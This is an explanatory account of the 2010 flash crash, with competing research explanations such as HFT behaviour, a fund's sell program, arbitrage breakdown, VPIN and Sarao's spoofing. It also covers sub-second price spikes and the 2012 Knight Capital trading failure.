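Many of the firms that supplied liquidity in shares then stopped trading. Their programs were built to switch off when prices moved too far, so that people could assess the situation. Those people had to work out whether the prices on their screens were data errors and whether their own computers were failing under the load. Because everything was falling at once, some feared there had been a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. They also had to check their losses and how much they were allowed to hold.

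Some firms offered worse prices or smaller quantities, and a significant number withdrew completely. Others went back to trading by hand, but because volume had risen nearly tenfold, they could follow only some of their usual shares. Dealers who normally filled small investors' orders from their own holdings began sending most of those orders to the exchanges, which increased competition for the few offers left there.

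Exchange figures held by the CFTC and SEC staff complicate this account. Together, the ten largest suppliers of liquidity on each exchange kept supplying more shares than they took, and they supplied more as volume rose after 2:40. But the figures show only the number of shares, so a firm that bought at extremely low prices would also count as a supplier. The total for ten firms can also stay high after several have left.

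Two safeguards at the exchanges may have thinned the market further. When a share was in slow mode on the New York Stock Exchange, other trading venues could bypass the exchange's offers in it. Some argued that this sent orders to venues with fewer buyers, while others thought that the slower auctions attracted buyers. At 2:37 Nasdaq also stopped forwarding orders to another exchange, NYSE Arca, and a sister exchange of Nasdaq did the same a minute later. The rules allowed this if an exchange repeatedly took more than a second to respond. Almost all ETFs had their main listing on NYSE Arca, so this might have hurt them most, but the staff knew of no broker that had cut its own connection to Arca before the market reached its low.

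Most shares still fell roughly as far as the index. About 86 percent of securities stayed within 10 percent of their 2:40 price even at their lowest point of the day. IBM lost about 5 percent and Intel about 4 percent, and Intel's bid-ask spread remained narrow. A minority fared far worse:

| Security | Price at 2:00 | Most extreme price | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procter & Gamble, consumer goods | $62.52 | $39.37 | 2:47:15 |
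| Accenture, consulting | $41.78 | $0.01 | 2:47:54 |
| Vanguard Total Stock Market, an ETF | $56.88 | $0.15 | 2:55:32 |
| Sotheby's, auction house | $32.15 | $99,999.9999 | 2:57:08 |

Accenture's share price collapsed in seven seconds. At 2:47:47 the highest bid was about $30, and by 2:47:54 the only bid left was a market maker's stub quote of one cent. Every market order to sell then went through at a penny, and stop-loss orders added more of them. Within a single second, some trades took place at one cent and others at more than $30. Sotheby's shares similarly reached almost $100,000 when buyers' orders met a stub quote on the selling side.

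The Vanguard fund's collapse was stranger because it tracks nearly the whole US share market. The fund followed the market down and most of the way back up with a narrow spread. Just before 2:55, almost ten minutes after the E-mini had begun to recover, its buyers disappeared. For a moment, anyone could have bought a share for 15 cents when the stocks behind it were worth more than $50. In principle, this is the easiest kind of error to correct, because dealers can exchange ETF shares for the shares they represent. But a firm that had switched off its programs or did not trust the price would not make the trade.

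Traders told the staff that, before returning to the market, they also weighed the risk that an exchange would cancel their trades. If a trader bought ETF shares at $20 when they should have been worth $50, and sold the underlying shares short to limit the risk, the exchange might later cancel the purchase as an obvious mistake. The trader would then still owe the underlying shares but no longer have the ETF to match them. A lower ETF price increased both the apparent profit and the chance of cancellation.

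ETFs accounted for 227 of the 326 securities in which the exchanges later cancelled trades, though they made up only about a tenth of all securities traded. In the preliminary report, the staff suspected that ETF market makers could not find reliable prices at which to hedge. The staff found no clear difference between the affected funds and others in how dealers had exchanged ETF shares for the underlying shares, but they had data from only four fund managers.

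The times of the cancelled trades show how late much of this damage came:

| Period | Trades later cancelled |
|---|---|
| Before 2:40 | 209 |
| 2:40 to 2:45 | 91 |
| 2:45 to 2:50 | 11,446 |
| 2:50 to 2:55 | 4,703 |
| 2:55 to 3:00 | 2,011 |
| After 3:00 | 2,301 |

Almost 99 percent of the worst trades in shares and ETFs took place after 2:45 p.m. The E-mini reached its low at 2:45:27, so most of these trades happened while the index as a whole was recovering.

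### What machines corrected, and what people had to undo

CME's computers made the fastest correction, stopping trading about a second after the price fell through the last of the buying offers. The halt was automatic, but people had written the rule beforehand, including the six-point limit and the length of the pause. Individual shares had no common safeguard of this kind, and the market-wide circuit breakers did not trigger. Even so, Accenture traded at one cent for only about seven seconds before offers near its earlier price returned.

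The wider market's recovery between 2:45 and 3:00 is harder to attribute to either programs or people. Programs that were still running did much of the trading, but many others restarted only after someone had checked the data and allowed them to. According to the final report, offers returned as traders had time to verify their data and systems, and by about 3:00 most securities were back at reasonable prices. People could do something useful in those 15 minutes, but they could not have done much about Accenture in seven seconds.

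Cancelling trades was entirely a human decision. After the market closed, officials from the exchanges and from FINRA, which oversees US brokers, agreed to cancel all 20,761 trades made at prices 60 percent or more away from the security's 2:40 price. (The final report places them all between 2:40 and 3:00, but the preliminary figures put about 2,500 outside that period.) More than a third were at five cents a share or less. At 2:40 prices, the shares involved would have been worth $212.4 million.

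The 60 percent limit was unusually high. For an isolated error in one or a few shares, the exchanges typically cancelled trades 10 to 20 percent away from the proper price. CFTC and SEC staff counted about 23,000 investor trades between 2:40 and 3:00 at prices 20 to 60 percent below the 2:40 level, and those trades stood. Someone who sold Procter & Gamble at $39.37, 36 percent below its 2:40 price, could not get the trade cancelled, although the share was above $60 again about a minute later. The officials had to set a limit somewhere, but they set it after they knew which trades it would cancel.

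Their decision also made extra work for the clearing houses, which complete trades by exchanging money for shares. The clearing houses delayed part of their processing that evening because exchanges sent their records late. By the next morning every member had paid what it owed, so the crash did not cause a chain of defaults.

Working out what had happened took much longer. Early news reports blamed an enormous order in Procter & Gamble, but that share began its steep fall only at 2:44, about four minutes after the indices. Investigators had to combine records from dozens of sources whose clocks did not match. Traders had made over 17 million trades between 2:00 and 3:00, and no single record covered all the orders. The first report came out twelve days after the crash, according to the *Statement by SEC Chairman Schapiro and CFTC Chairman Gensler* of 1 October 2010. The final one took almost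 five months.

Accenture was trading near its old price again within seconds, but the recovery did not help investors who had just sold their shares for a penny each. They got their shares back only because officials cancelled the sales that evening.

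## Competing explanations of the 2010 crash

So much went wrong at once on 6 May that the sequence of events alone does not explain why the E-mini lost about 5 percent in five minutes. Researchers and officials have blamed high-frequency traders, a mutual fund's selling program, a breakdown of arbitrage, well-informed sellers, late price data, and a trader in London who posted orders he did not want filled. Several of these explanations can be true together.

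### Sixteen fast accounts

Kirilenko and colleagues had the best data on who traded, with records from more than 15,000 accounts. In the 2017 version of their paper, Kirilenko and colleagues picked out the market's go-betweens by how they had traded on 3 to 5 May, so that nobody's behaviour in the crash affected the sorting. An account qualified if it met three conditions:

- It traded at least 10 contracts on one of those days.
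- Its net position at the end of the day averaged no more than 5 percent of its volume.
- During the day its position stayed close to that final level, typically within 0.5 percent of its volume.

The 16 qualifying accounts with the most trades counted as "high-frequency traders", and the rest, almost 190 on an average day, counted as "market makers". A high-frequency trader's account traded about 30 times as often as a market maker's. The classification did not use latency because the records gave times only to the second.

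The HFTs together never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, and the market makers never held more than 1,500. The mutual fund was selling 75,000, far more than both groups would take. Shortly before the pause, while the price was dropping fast, the HFTs also sold about 2,000 of the contracts they had bought earlier.

To find out whether this was unusual, Kirilenko and colleagues tested whether the second-by-second link between each group's holdings and the price changed during the crash. They found that it changed for the market makers but found no significant change overall for the HFTs.

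The evidence that high-frequency traders (HFTs) traded much the same way during the fall is weaker than it sounds, because the fall supplied only 13 minutes of data. In the 2014 version of their paper, Kirilenko and colleagues estimated that outside the crash HFTs bought about 31 more contracts in a second when the price rose by a quarter of a point. During the fall that figure changed by about 1, but with a standard error of about 7, so the true change could have been 40 percent in either direction. The records also cover only completed trades, so they don't show whether HFTs cancelled their waiting offers, the behaviour that worried Haldane.

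The same estimates do change clearly after the pause. As the price recovered, the figure went from plus 31 to about minus 9, meaning HFTs now sold when the price rose, so they were unlikely to have driven the recovery. Kirilenko and colleagues attribute the recovery to long-term buyers and "opportunistic" traders, a mixed group that includes arbitrageurs.

They described the HFTs' role differently in each version of the paper, although the four days of data stayed the same:

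| Version | Main conclusion about HFTs |
|---|---|
| Kirilenko and colleagues, 2011 | They did not trigger the crash, but their response to heavy selling made prices more volatile |
| Kirilenko and colleagues, 2014 | They did not cause the crash, but contributed to it by trading ahead of slower traders |
| Kirilenko and colleagues, 2017 | They did not change their trading pattern when prices fell |

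The 2014 version includes an example of how HFTs might contribute to a crash. Suppose only 100 contracts are left at the best bid of 1,000.00. HFTs that expect the price to drop sell all 100 and immediately post their own bids at 999.75. If the selling continues, they buy back at 999.75 and make $1,250 in total. On a calm day, this makes the price change a few milliseconds sooner. In a falling market, it makes it riskier for slower market makers to stand ready to buy. Some of them withdraw, so the next price level empties sooner.

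On 3 to 5 May, HFTs accounted for about 34 percent of the buying that traded immediately against waiting offers, but 58 percent of such buying in the last 100 contracts before a price increase. Selling followed the same pattern. On 6 May, their share of those last 100 contracts fell to 39 percent, and opportunistic traders' share rose to make up most of the difference. Kirilenko and colleagues could not measure how much this trading cost market makers, because the CFTC had ended academic access to the data after they published their first results.

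The 2017 summary and conclusion no longer include the claim that HFTs contributed to the crash, though the text still mentions the sale of 2,000 contracts. The 2014 and 2017 conclusions are compatible, because a firm that always sells quickly when prices fall will make a crash worse without changing its behaviour.

### The large seller

The CFTC and SEC staff blamed the mutual fund's program for setting off the crash in an already nervous market. The best support for this is that long-term buying fell short of long-term selling from 2:32 to 2:45. Based on the figures in Kirilenko and colleagues' 2014 version, the shortfall was 33,934 contracts, close to the roughly 35,000 the program sold, so without the program the two would almost have matched. This is not proof, since many buyers came only because the price had fallen, and some sellers may have sold for the same reason.

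The day after the final report appeared, CME Group defended the fund's trades as a legitimate hedge. It pointed out that the fund had made less than 5 percent of all sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the decline, and had done more than half of its selling while the price was rising.

The 5 percent figure makes the program look smaller than it was, because much of the total volume was traders passing the same contracts back and forth. Total volume in those minutes was roughly 420,000 contracts, about three times the HFTs' 140,000. The program's 5 percent was about 20,000 contracts, five times the most the HFTs ever held.

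CME's point about the recovery is stronger. In the 23 minutes after the pause, long-term sellers sold 110,177 contracts net, more than they sold during the fall, but the price rose because long-term buyers bought 110,369.

In *Flash crash report is superficial and disappointing*, the finance professor J. R. Varma (2010) read the official report as suggesting that the trouble started when the fund had sold its first 3,300 contracts, worth $180 million. He thought traders must have sold a few thousand contracts just as quickly on other days, and wanted the staff to compare what happened then. In the final report, however, 3,300 contracts is the combined holding that the HFTs had built up, and investors were selling far more.

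Varma also called it "pure speculation" that HFTs' trading had tricked the program into selling faster, and wanted the staff to test the idea with a simulation. CME's figure, a share below 5 percent, gives some support to this doubt. The program aimed for 9 percent of the previous minute's volume, so other trading was probably growing much faster than the program's own. The feedback may well have been real, but if so, the program was following a surge in volume that came mostly from other traders.

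### When arbitrage stopped working

The program's order was large but still small relative to the whole US share market, so it matters why buyers elsewhere did not absorb more of it. Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen blame a breakdown of arbitrage in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* (2018). If arbitrageurs stop passing the selling on to SPY, the seller can sell only to buyers in the E-mini's own order book, so the same order moves the price further.

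Their evidence is the gap between prices in different markets. Menkveld (2017) explains in *Prices Vibrate Before They Crash* that they used a standard statistical method to detect when this gap became abnormally wide. The gap reached that point seconds before the steepest drop, both between the E-mini and SPY and between exchanges for the 31 hardest-hit shares in the index. For example, prices on BATS for shares of the manufacturer 3M diverged from those on other exchanges just before the plunge. Yueshen adds in INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* that the shares whose prices diverged first were also the first to crash.

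Menkveld and Yueshen put the breakdown between the E-mini and SPY at about 2:44:27. By then the E-mini had been falling steeply for more than three minutes, so the breakdown cannot have started the crash, though it may have deepened the fall in the last minute.

The price gap also lasted until about 2:53:33, well into the recovery. At the widest point, a trader could buy the E-mini for over 1 percent less than others were bidding for SPY. The fund sold most of its contracts during this period, and Yueshen estimates that it lost between $98.6 million and $229.8 million as a result, or 2.4 to 5.6 percent of its order's value.

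Such a gap should have attracted arbitrageurs at once. In *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction* (2016), Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin examined complete order-book data for the E-mini and for SPY on Nasdaq to find out why it didn't. Until the pause, offers in SPY kept changing within 7 or 8 milliseconds of a change in the E-mini's price, as usual. Traders in New Jersey were therefore still receiving price information from Chicago after arbitrage had broken down. After the pause, this link disappeared until about 2:55.

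Aldrich and colleagues suspect that the arbitrageurs had reached the position limits set by the firms that guarantee their trades. They had bought the E-mini and sold SPY throughout the decline. In a normal market, prices move both ways and arbitrageurs can close old positions, but during the crash they could not. For about three minutes after 2:46:30, the gap between the two prices was at least five index points, or $250 a contract, and few traders were still allowed to take the profit. If they are right, the market needed traders with available capital, and faster computers would not have helped.

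Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence "suggestive". When prices fall very fast, they differ more between exchanges because some traders update their offers later than others, so the crash could have caused the gaps.

### "Toxic" order flow

David Easley, Marcos López de Prado and Maureen O'Hara focused on market makers' losses. Order flow is "toxic" to market makers when the people trading with them know better where the price is heading. Market makers who keep losing to such traders eventually leave the market.

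To measure this danger, they divide trading into buckets of equal volume and compare buying with selling in each. If buyers started 700 of the trades in a bucket of 1,000 contracts and sellers started 300, the imbalance is 400/1,000, or 0.4. The average imbalance over many buckets is called VPIN, short for volume-synchronized probability of informed trading. López de Prado told the press it could have given two hours' warning on 6 May. Andersen and Bondarenko quote him in *VPIN under Ideal Trade Classification* as saying it would work much better than a circuit breaker, which acts only after the damage has spread.

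In *VPIN and the flash crash* (2014), Torben Andersen and Oleg Bondarenko report that VPIN predicted short-term volatility poorly and reached its record high after the crash, not before. They attribute most of its predictive power to a mechanical link with trading intensity. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara replied in *VPIN and the Flash Crash: A rejoinder* (2014) that their critics had attacked a method they did not recommend and that independent research had confirmed the measure. The two sides disagree partly over how to identify trades started by buyers. Easley and colleagues infer this from price changes, but Andersen and Bondarenko answered that using exact records reverses the results.

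The rebound is a better reason to doubt that informed sellers caused the crash. Anyone who sold the E-mini near 1,056 did badly, since the price was back at 1,118 within eight minutes. The mutual fund, the largest seller, was hedging and had no special knowledge of where the price was going. Market makers may have feared that the sellers knew something, and that fear, though mistaken, could have been enough to make them withdraw.

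### Late prices and scattered venues

Traders may also have left because they could not trust their data. Aldrich and colleagues found that from 2:42:45, someone was reporting off-exchange trades in SPY late. Off-exchange trading made up about 18 percent of SPY's volume that day, and the rules allowed 90 seconds to report each trade. As a result, for three and a half minutes old prices appeared in the public data as if they were new, and the reported price jumped between old and current prices. In 878 quarter-second intervals that day, all after 2:42:45, the highest and lowest reported prices were more than 50 cents apart. None of the 33 other days in their sample had more than one such interval.

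Aldrich and colleagues acknowledge that the delays may have been only a symptom of heavy trading, but they suggest that the delays, rather than CME's five-second pause, could explain when the market turned. In their data, the recovery began about 15 seconds after the E-mini reopened, when the delays briefly stopped. The pause is a better fit for the data in the 2011 version of Kirilenko and colleagues' paper, where the E-mini rose rapidly from 2:45:38, only five seconds after it reopened, and never went below its earlier low.

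The CFTC and SEC staff had dismissed late public data as a cause because most of the trading firms they interviewed bought their data directly from the exchanges. Varma objected that nobody had interviewed small investors. The data company Nanex claimed that the published Dow Jones index was 80 seconds late, so people watching it might have thought the market was still falling and sold in panic after it had started to recover. This could help explain the bizarre share prices after 2:45, but it cannot explain why the E-mini began to fall at 2:41.

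According to Kirilenko and colleagues, Ananth Madhavan found in 2012 that trading in the ETFs whose prices fell to stub-quote levels was unusually scattered across venues. That helps to explain which funds collapsed, but not why the E-mini, which trades on only one exchange, crashed first.

### Navinder Sarao's orders

In April 2015, US authorities accused Navinder Sarao, a futures trader in London, of contributing to the crash by "spoofing", which meant placing orders he intended to cancel before anyone could trade against them. According to the charges, one of his programs most often offered 600 contracts for sale at each of four prices some way above the market. Other traders would allegedly see many contracts for sale and lower their prices, and Sarao could profit from the move.

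The CFTC's complaint, quoted by Aldrich and colleagues, alleged that Sarao's orders on 6 May put between $170 million and more than $200 million of "persistent downward pressure" on the E-mini. For a time they made up 20 to 29 percent of all sell orders in the book and nearly equaled all the buy orders combined. The complaint accused him of creating artificial prices on at least twelve days, but the government did not allege that he had intended a crash. In 2016 Sarao pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing, and neither crime requires proof that his orders brought the market down.

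Aldrich and colleagues tested how much such orders move prices, using 34 trading days in 2010 and 2011. An extra 2,400 contracts at those price levels was associated with a fall of at most 0.0135 basis points (hundredths of a percent) over the next five seconds, whereas the E-mini fell about 500 basis points in the crash. When they left out 6 May, the effect was no longer statistically significant. The order book had been similarly lopsided on several days in late April and early May without a crash.

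These estimates describe an average effect, and an order that does nothing when the order book is full might still scare traders away when it is thin. The paper acknowledges that it cannot rule this out. Still, the government's case establishes that Sarao tried to deceive other traders, but offers much less evidence connecting that deception to the 5 percent fall.

### Simulated crashes

Researchers have built artificial markets so that they can rerun 6 May without the mutual fund or without the HFTs. Aldrich and colleagues simulated a market with two HFTs and one ordinary trader who represents everyone else. The ordinary trader buys, sells and posts offers at random. If the price falls two steps in a row, an HFT sells to every buyer at the best bid and posts new offers one step lower. It does the opposite if the price rises.

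Each run simulated about 17 minutes of trading, and a 5 percent move within a minute counted as a crash. The researchers varied how often the ordinary trader could act and made 100 runs for each setting. They then repeated the runs with somewhat more selling to represent the mutual fund.

| Chance that the ordinary trader acts | Runs with a crash | With extra selling |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 2% |
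| 70% | 11% | 22% |
| 60% | 45% | 54% |
| 50% | 53% | 68% |
| 10% | 80% | 92% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 100% |

Aldrich and colleagues take this as support for the official account. But in their model, the large seller matters less than the mix of traders. Cutting the ordinary trader's share from 80 to 60 percent raises the crash rate from 0 to 45 percent, and the extra selling then adds only 9 percentage points. The simulation also doesn't test the feedback that Varma doubted, because the simulated fund sells at a steady rate regardless of trading volume.

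A simulation like this can prove that certain rules are enough to produce a crash, but not that traders followed them on 6 May, since many other sets of rules could produce the same price path. The HFTs' rule was designed to make them pass contracts down the price ladder, and the paper acknowledges that this rule does not accurately describe real firms. The model would be more convincing if it also predicted something that was not built into it, such as how many contracts the HFTs would hold or how long the recovery would take.

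### Trigger, amplifier and missing correction

Many of these explanations are compatible because they concern different parts of the crash. The mutual fund's program is the most likely trigger, given the size of the shortfall and how thin the order book already was. The HFTs probably amplified the fall when they sold their 2,000 contracts, and market makers who withdrew left fewer buy orders to absorb the next sale. Late data may have led some of them to withdraw. Prices then did not correct as they usually would, because arbitrageurs could no longer pass the selling on to other markets and too few long-term buyers had yet arrived.

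Some claims about the crash conflict. VPIN cannot have given two hours' warning if it was a poor predictor that peaked too late. If Sarao's orders were necessary for the crash, the estimates by Aldrich and colleagues must fail to capture how traders behave in a thin market. The trading pause and the end of the late reports are rival explanations of the turning point, unless the pause gave the late reporters time to catch up.

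The finding that HFTs behaved normally in one sense puts more blame on the market, because a faulty program could have been repaired without changing the rest of the system. Kirilenko and colleagues draw on a 2008 model by Jennifer Huang and Jiang Wang in which a market can crash without bad news or a mistake, even when everyone acts reasonably. Market makers pay a cost to be present all the time, so they limit how much risk they take on. When an unusually large sell order arrives, the price has to fall a long way before anyone else will buy.

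The crash counts against the idea that traders looking after their own interests will keep prices about right at every moment, but it does not show that slower or more centralised trading would have done better. The economist Fischer Black argued in 1971, when exchanges were first considering automation, that large orders would always move prices, whatever the technology. Long-term buyers returned without being ordered to, because the price was low, much as Hayek would have expected. They bought 110,000 contracts in 23 minutes, but only after the E-mini had fallen 5 percent and an exchange rule had paused trading.

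## Faults faster than people can correct: brief price spikes and Knight Capital

The crash of 6 May 2010 lasted long enough for people to check their data and decide whether to resume trading, but many sudden price movements end before anyone can see them. In 2012, a fault at the broker Knight Capital lasted about 45 minutes, and the staff watching it could not stop it in time.

### Spikes of less than a second and a half

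Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012), in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, searched share prices that the data company Nanex had recorded to the millisecond. They looked for movements that met three conditions:

- The price moved at least ten times in one direction before moving back.
- It changed by more than 0.8 percent in total.
- The whole movement took less than 1.5 seconds.

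"Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time" (*Scientific Reports*, 2013) reports 18,520 brief price spikes, upward and downward, between 2006 and 2011, or roughly 14 per trading day across all the shares it covered. Two of its examples lasted 25 milliseconds, a tenth of the time a person needs to respond to an expected signal.

That title refers to their boldest claim, that spikes shorter than about a human reaction time follow a different pattern from longer ones. Over longer periods, the sizes of price changes roughly follow a power law, which means that each doubling in size makes a change rarer by about the same factor. Spikes that lasted more than a second fitted a power law well. As Johnson and colleagues included shorter spikes, the fit broke down at durations of about 650 milliseconds for falls and 950 for rises. They noted that a chess grandmaster takes about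 650 milliseconds to realise that her king is in checkmate. They suggested that traders might react more slowly to rises because most of them own shares and see no danger in a higher price. They concluded that people and machines set prices together over periods longer than about a second, and that machines alone set them over shorter periods.

### How programs could crowd together

To explain the change, Johnson and colleagues used a model in which traders, human or machine, watch whether the price rose or fell in each of the last *m* steps. A strategy is a rule for which way to trade after each possible history. Every trader has a few strategies, uses whichever has done best lately, and stays out if none has done well enough. The model contains 2^(*m*+1) strategies, so traders who look back only a few steps have few to choose from. If there are many more traders than strategies, large groups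 use the same one and buy or sell at the same time.

Their formulas give the typical size of a price change. For an invented market of 1,000 traders, in arbitrary units:

| Steps remembered (*m*) | Different strategies | Traders per strategy | Typical price change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,048 | 0.5 | 23 |
| 5 | 64 | 16 | 72 to 102 |
| 3 | 16 | 63 | 144 to 204 |

If all 1,000 traders tossed coins instead, the figure would be about 32. Crowding makes price changes several times larger, although no trader intends to follow the others.

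In *Brave new world*, another Foresight review, Johnson and Zhao explain why fast programs might share a few strategies. Code that must run in a fraction of a second has to be simple. Trading firms also hire from the same pool of people, who have similar training and go to the same conferences. Because firms keep their programs secret, they may never find out that their rivals use the same strategy.

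Spikes in the model can reverse without outside help. Suppose *m* is 3 and many traders' best strategy is to sell after three falls. Each fall then leads to another. If many traders also have strategies of buying after three rises, the price can shoot back up once it has risen three times in a row. Otherwise it stays down. Johnson and colleagues propose more variety among traders as a remedy. Adding some traders with randomly chosen strategies would shrink the model's spikes by up to about 30 percent, and adding some that oppose the most popular strategies would shrink them about tenfold.

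This shows that crowding could cause brief spikes. The price data do not record who traded, and Johnson and colleagues acknowledged that they might need that information to choose between their explanation and others.

### One large order can look like a crowd

Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, blame trading rules instead. They examined 5,140 spikes that met the same definition, from September to November 2008 and from May 2010, and traced most of them to intermarket sweep orders.

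Under the 2005 rule, an exchange must respect better prices elsewhere. The sender of a sweep order takes over that duty and must, at the same time, send the other exchanges enough orders to use up the best price displayed on each. The exchange that receives the sweep order can then execute it immediately. But the rule protects only the best price on each exchange, not the offers behind it.

Suppose exchange A has bids for 100 shares each at $20.00, $19.90 and $19.80. Exchange B has bids for 100 shares at $20.00 and 5,000 at $19.99. Someone who wants to sell 400 shares quickly sends 100 to B and a sweep order for 300 to A. The price on A falls 1 percent, although buyers on B would have taken those 300 shares for a cent less than the starting price. A real spike needs at least ten steps, but one order can produce them all because it trades separately with each resting order it reaches.

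On 7 October 2008 the price of Goldman Sachs shares fell 1.6 percent in less than 400 milliseconds and immediately returned to its earlier level. Of the 58 trades in the fall, 57 came from sweep orders. Across the sample, Golub and colleagues attributed 67.9 percent of spikes to sweep orders and 4.6 percent to ordinary orders that exchanges passed to one another. They could not classify the other 27.5 percent.

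They still suspected HFTs, because ordinary investors cannot usually send sweep orders, but presented this as speculation. Their evidence does not rule out crowding either, since several firms could send sweep orders at the same moment.

In *Impact and Recovery Process of Mini Flash Crashes* (2017), Braun, Fiegen and colleagues tried to distinguish between the two explanations. Many small orders should move the best bid or ask in small steps, while one large order should move it in a single jump. Of 5,529 spikes in S&P 500 shares in 2007 and 2008, nearly 60 percent contained a single jump of at least half a percent. In more than 40 percent, one jump was large enough to meet the 0.8 percent condition by itself. But their records gave times only to the second, so they had to space the trades evenly within each second.

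Thin order books may also explain why the ten shares with the most spikes in Johnson's data all belonged to financial companies. Johnson and colleagues suggested that the spikes might have a hidden link to the financial crisis, like small cracks that appear before a structure breaks. Braun and colleagues counted 124 spikes in Goldman Sachs shares in 2008 and nine in Apple's. Goldman's order book had many empty price levels, so an order of a given size moved its price much further.

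Better records support this explanation. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* covers 100 heavily traded shares in each of 2014 and 2021, with times to the millisecond or finer. Bid-ask spreads were already widening before the spikes began, and the largest jumps tended to follow small amounts of trading. Most spikes came just after the market opened or just after it closed, when order books are thin. The paper suggests that traders cancelled offers and left gaps in the order book, so the next market order moved the price sharply, but it lacks the full order-book data needed to confirm this.

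### Does the break at human reaction time survive?

The change in the size pattern may be real, since none of these later studies repeated that test. But it is poor evidence that machines alone set prices at timescales below one second. People react too slowly to respond during a 25-millisecond spike, but a person can cause one by sending a single large order, because the exchange's computer works through the order book at its own speed.

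The match with human speed is also loose. Johnson and colleagues could have defined human speed by the 250 milliseconds of a simple reaction, or by the minutes that traders needed on 6 May to judge whether prices were real. Sample size may matter too. Spikes of 100 to 200 milliseconds were about ten times as common as those of 900 to 1,000, so the slowest group contained few spikes, and a small sample makes it harder to reject any pattern.

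The evidence conflicts on whether HFTs make sudden moves worse. Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues (2018), in *High frequency trading and extreme price movements*, found that HFTs on average absorbed other traders' imbalances during extreme moves, and found little evidence that HFTs caused them. This held only when a single share moved. When several shares moved sharply at once, HFTs took more liquidity than they supplied, which suggests they may worsen falls on days like 6 May, when almost everything fell together.

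Brogaard and colleagues measured price changes over ten seconds. Desagre, Laly and colleagues (2019) studied 74 Nasdaq shares over 1.5 seconds and found that HFTs made extreme moves significantly worse by one measure, while slower traders helped prices recover. Both results could be right if HFTs sell in the first second of a fall and buy soon afterwards.

### How many spikes reversed

Some spikes almost fully reversed before anyone could have noticed them and stepped in. In the 2007 and 2008 data, Braun and colleagues found that about a quarter of spikes had done so after a single trade.

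The popular name "mini flash crash" is misleading because it implies that the price comes back. Fewer than 40 percent of the spikes had reversed completely within 100 trades, and about 30 percent had reversed by less than a fifth. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* likewise found that most prices in 2014 and 2021 stayed at the extreme for the first few trades. Some of those prices may have been right, since many of the spikes date from the autumn of 2008, when traders often had good reason to change their minds about what a bank was worth.

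The bid-ask spread can also stay wide after a price recovers. Golub and colleagues found that the spread across all exchanges averaged 0.24 percent in the minute before a spike and 0.58 percent in the minute after. In 38 percent of spikes, the best displayed offer disappeared without anyone trading against it.

People did have to step in after one of the best-known spikes. On 23 March 2012 the exchange operator BATS sold its own shares to the public for the first time. They opened at $15.25, and within 1.5 seconds a series of sweep orders on Nasdaq drove the price down to $0.0002. BATS withdrew the shares from trading that day.

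### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

A brief price spike usually ends when the orders behind it run out, but at Knight Capital a program kept producing new ones. Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. The SEC's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied, traces the fault to 2003.

That year Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg, but left its code on the servers that sent orders to the exchanges. These servers split each customer's parent order into child orders. Power Peg had a counter that stopped it once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and did not test Power Peg again. If anyone turned it on after that, it would send child orders endlessly.

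In July 2012 Knight prepared new code for a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors. The code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the marker on incoming orders that had activated Power Peg. Knight began installing the new code on 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check. The marker therefore activated the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

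At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system at Knight began emailing staff the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30, which gave staff almost an hour and a half to find the fault before it could do any damage. But Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

Once the market opened, Power Peg turned 212 small customer orders into millions of child orders. In about 45 minutes, these orders produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies, and in the other 74 it had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own and would have to buy back.

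Senior staff saw the position growing at the opening, in an account for trades that Knight's systems could not match to a customer's order. The account had a $2 million limit, but nothing enforced it. The monitoring screen did not show the limits or raise an alarm, and it lagged when volume was high. The account also held other kinds of trades, so staff could not quickly tell where the position had come from.

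Knight's technical staff looked for the cause while the servers went on trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, they took the natural step of undoing the recent change, removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working. But customers' orders still carried the marker, which activated Power Peg on those servers as well. Disconnecting the system would have stopped the losses before anyone had found the cause, but Knight had given them no clear guidance on when to do so.

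Johnson and Zhao had written that a person with a big enough stop button could in principle halt a crash lasting only a few seconds. Knight's staff had 45 minutes and, unlike the insolvent firm in Haldane's example, saw the trouble almost at once, but they spent the time working out what was wrong.

Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million for every minute the program ran. The loss pushed the firm to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). In July 2013 Knight merged with another trading firm, GETCO.

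### Why other traders could not stop it

Knight's orders pushed prices away from where they should have been. Other traders could profit by pushing them back, but doing so did not stop the program that was distorting prices.

Suppose traders remove half of a pricing error in each round, as in the stable case described earlier, while a faulty program adds $1 to it. The error is $1 after the first round, then $1.50, then $1.75, and it levels off at $2. In general, it levels off at the amount the program adds each round divided by *a*, the fraction that traders remove. The market therefore keeps the error within bounds, but the program loses money on every trade it makes at a bad price, so its total loss keeps growing.

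In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading volume and the price moved by more than 10 percent. Losses like Knight's eventually remove a bad trader from the market, but only when it runs out of money.

### Limits that act before a trade

The safeguard that should have stopped Knight already existed. In November 2010 the SEC adopted the market access rule, which requires brokers that trade directly on exchanges to have controls reasonably designed to block three kinds of order:

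- orders that would take a customer or the firm past a credit or capital limit set in advance
- orders whose price or size is out of bounds, either singly or over a short period
- orders that appear to be duplicates

A computer makes these checks after a program has decided to trade but before the order leaves the firm. People set the limits beforehand, when they have time to think, so the check works even if nobody notices or understands the fault. A faster program can't avoid the check, because every order has to go through it.

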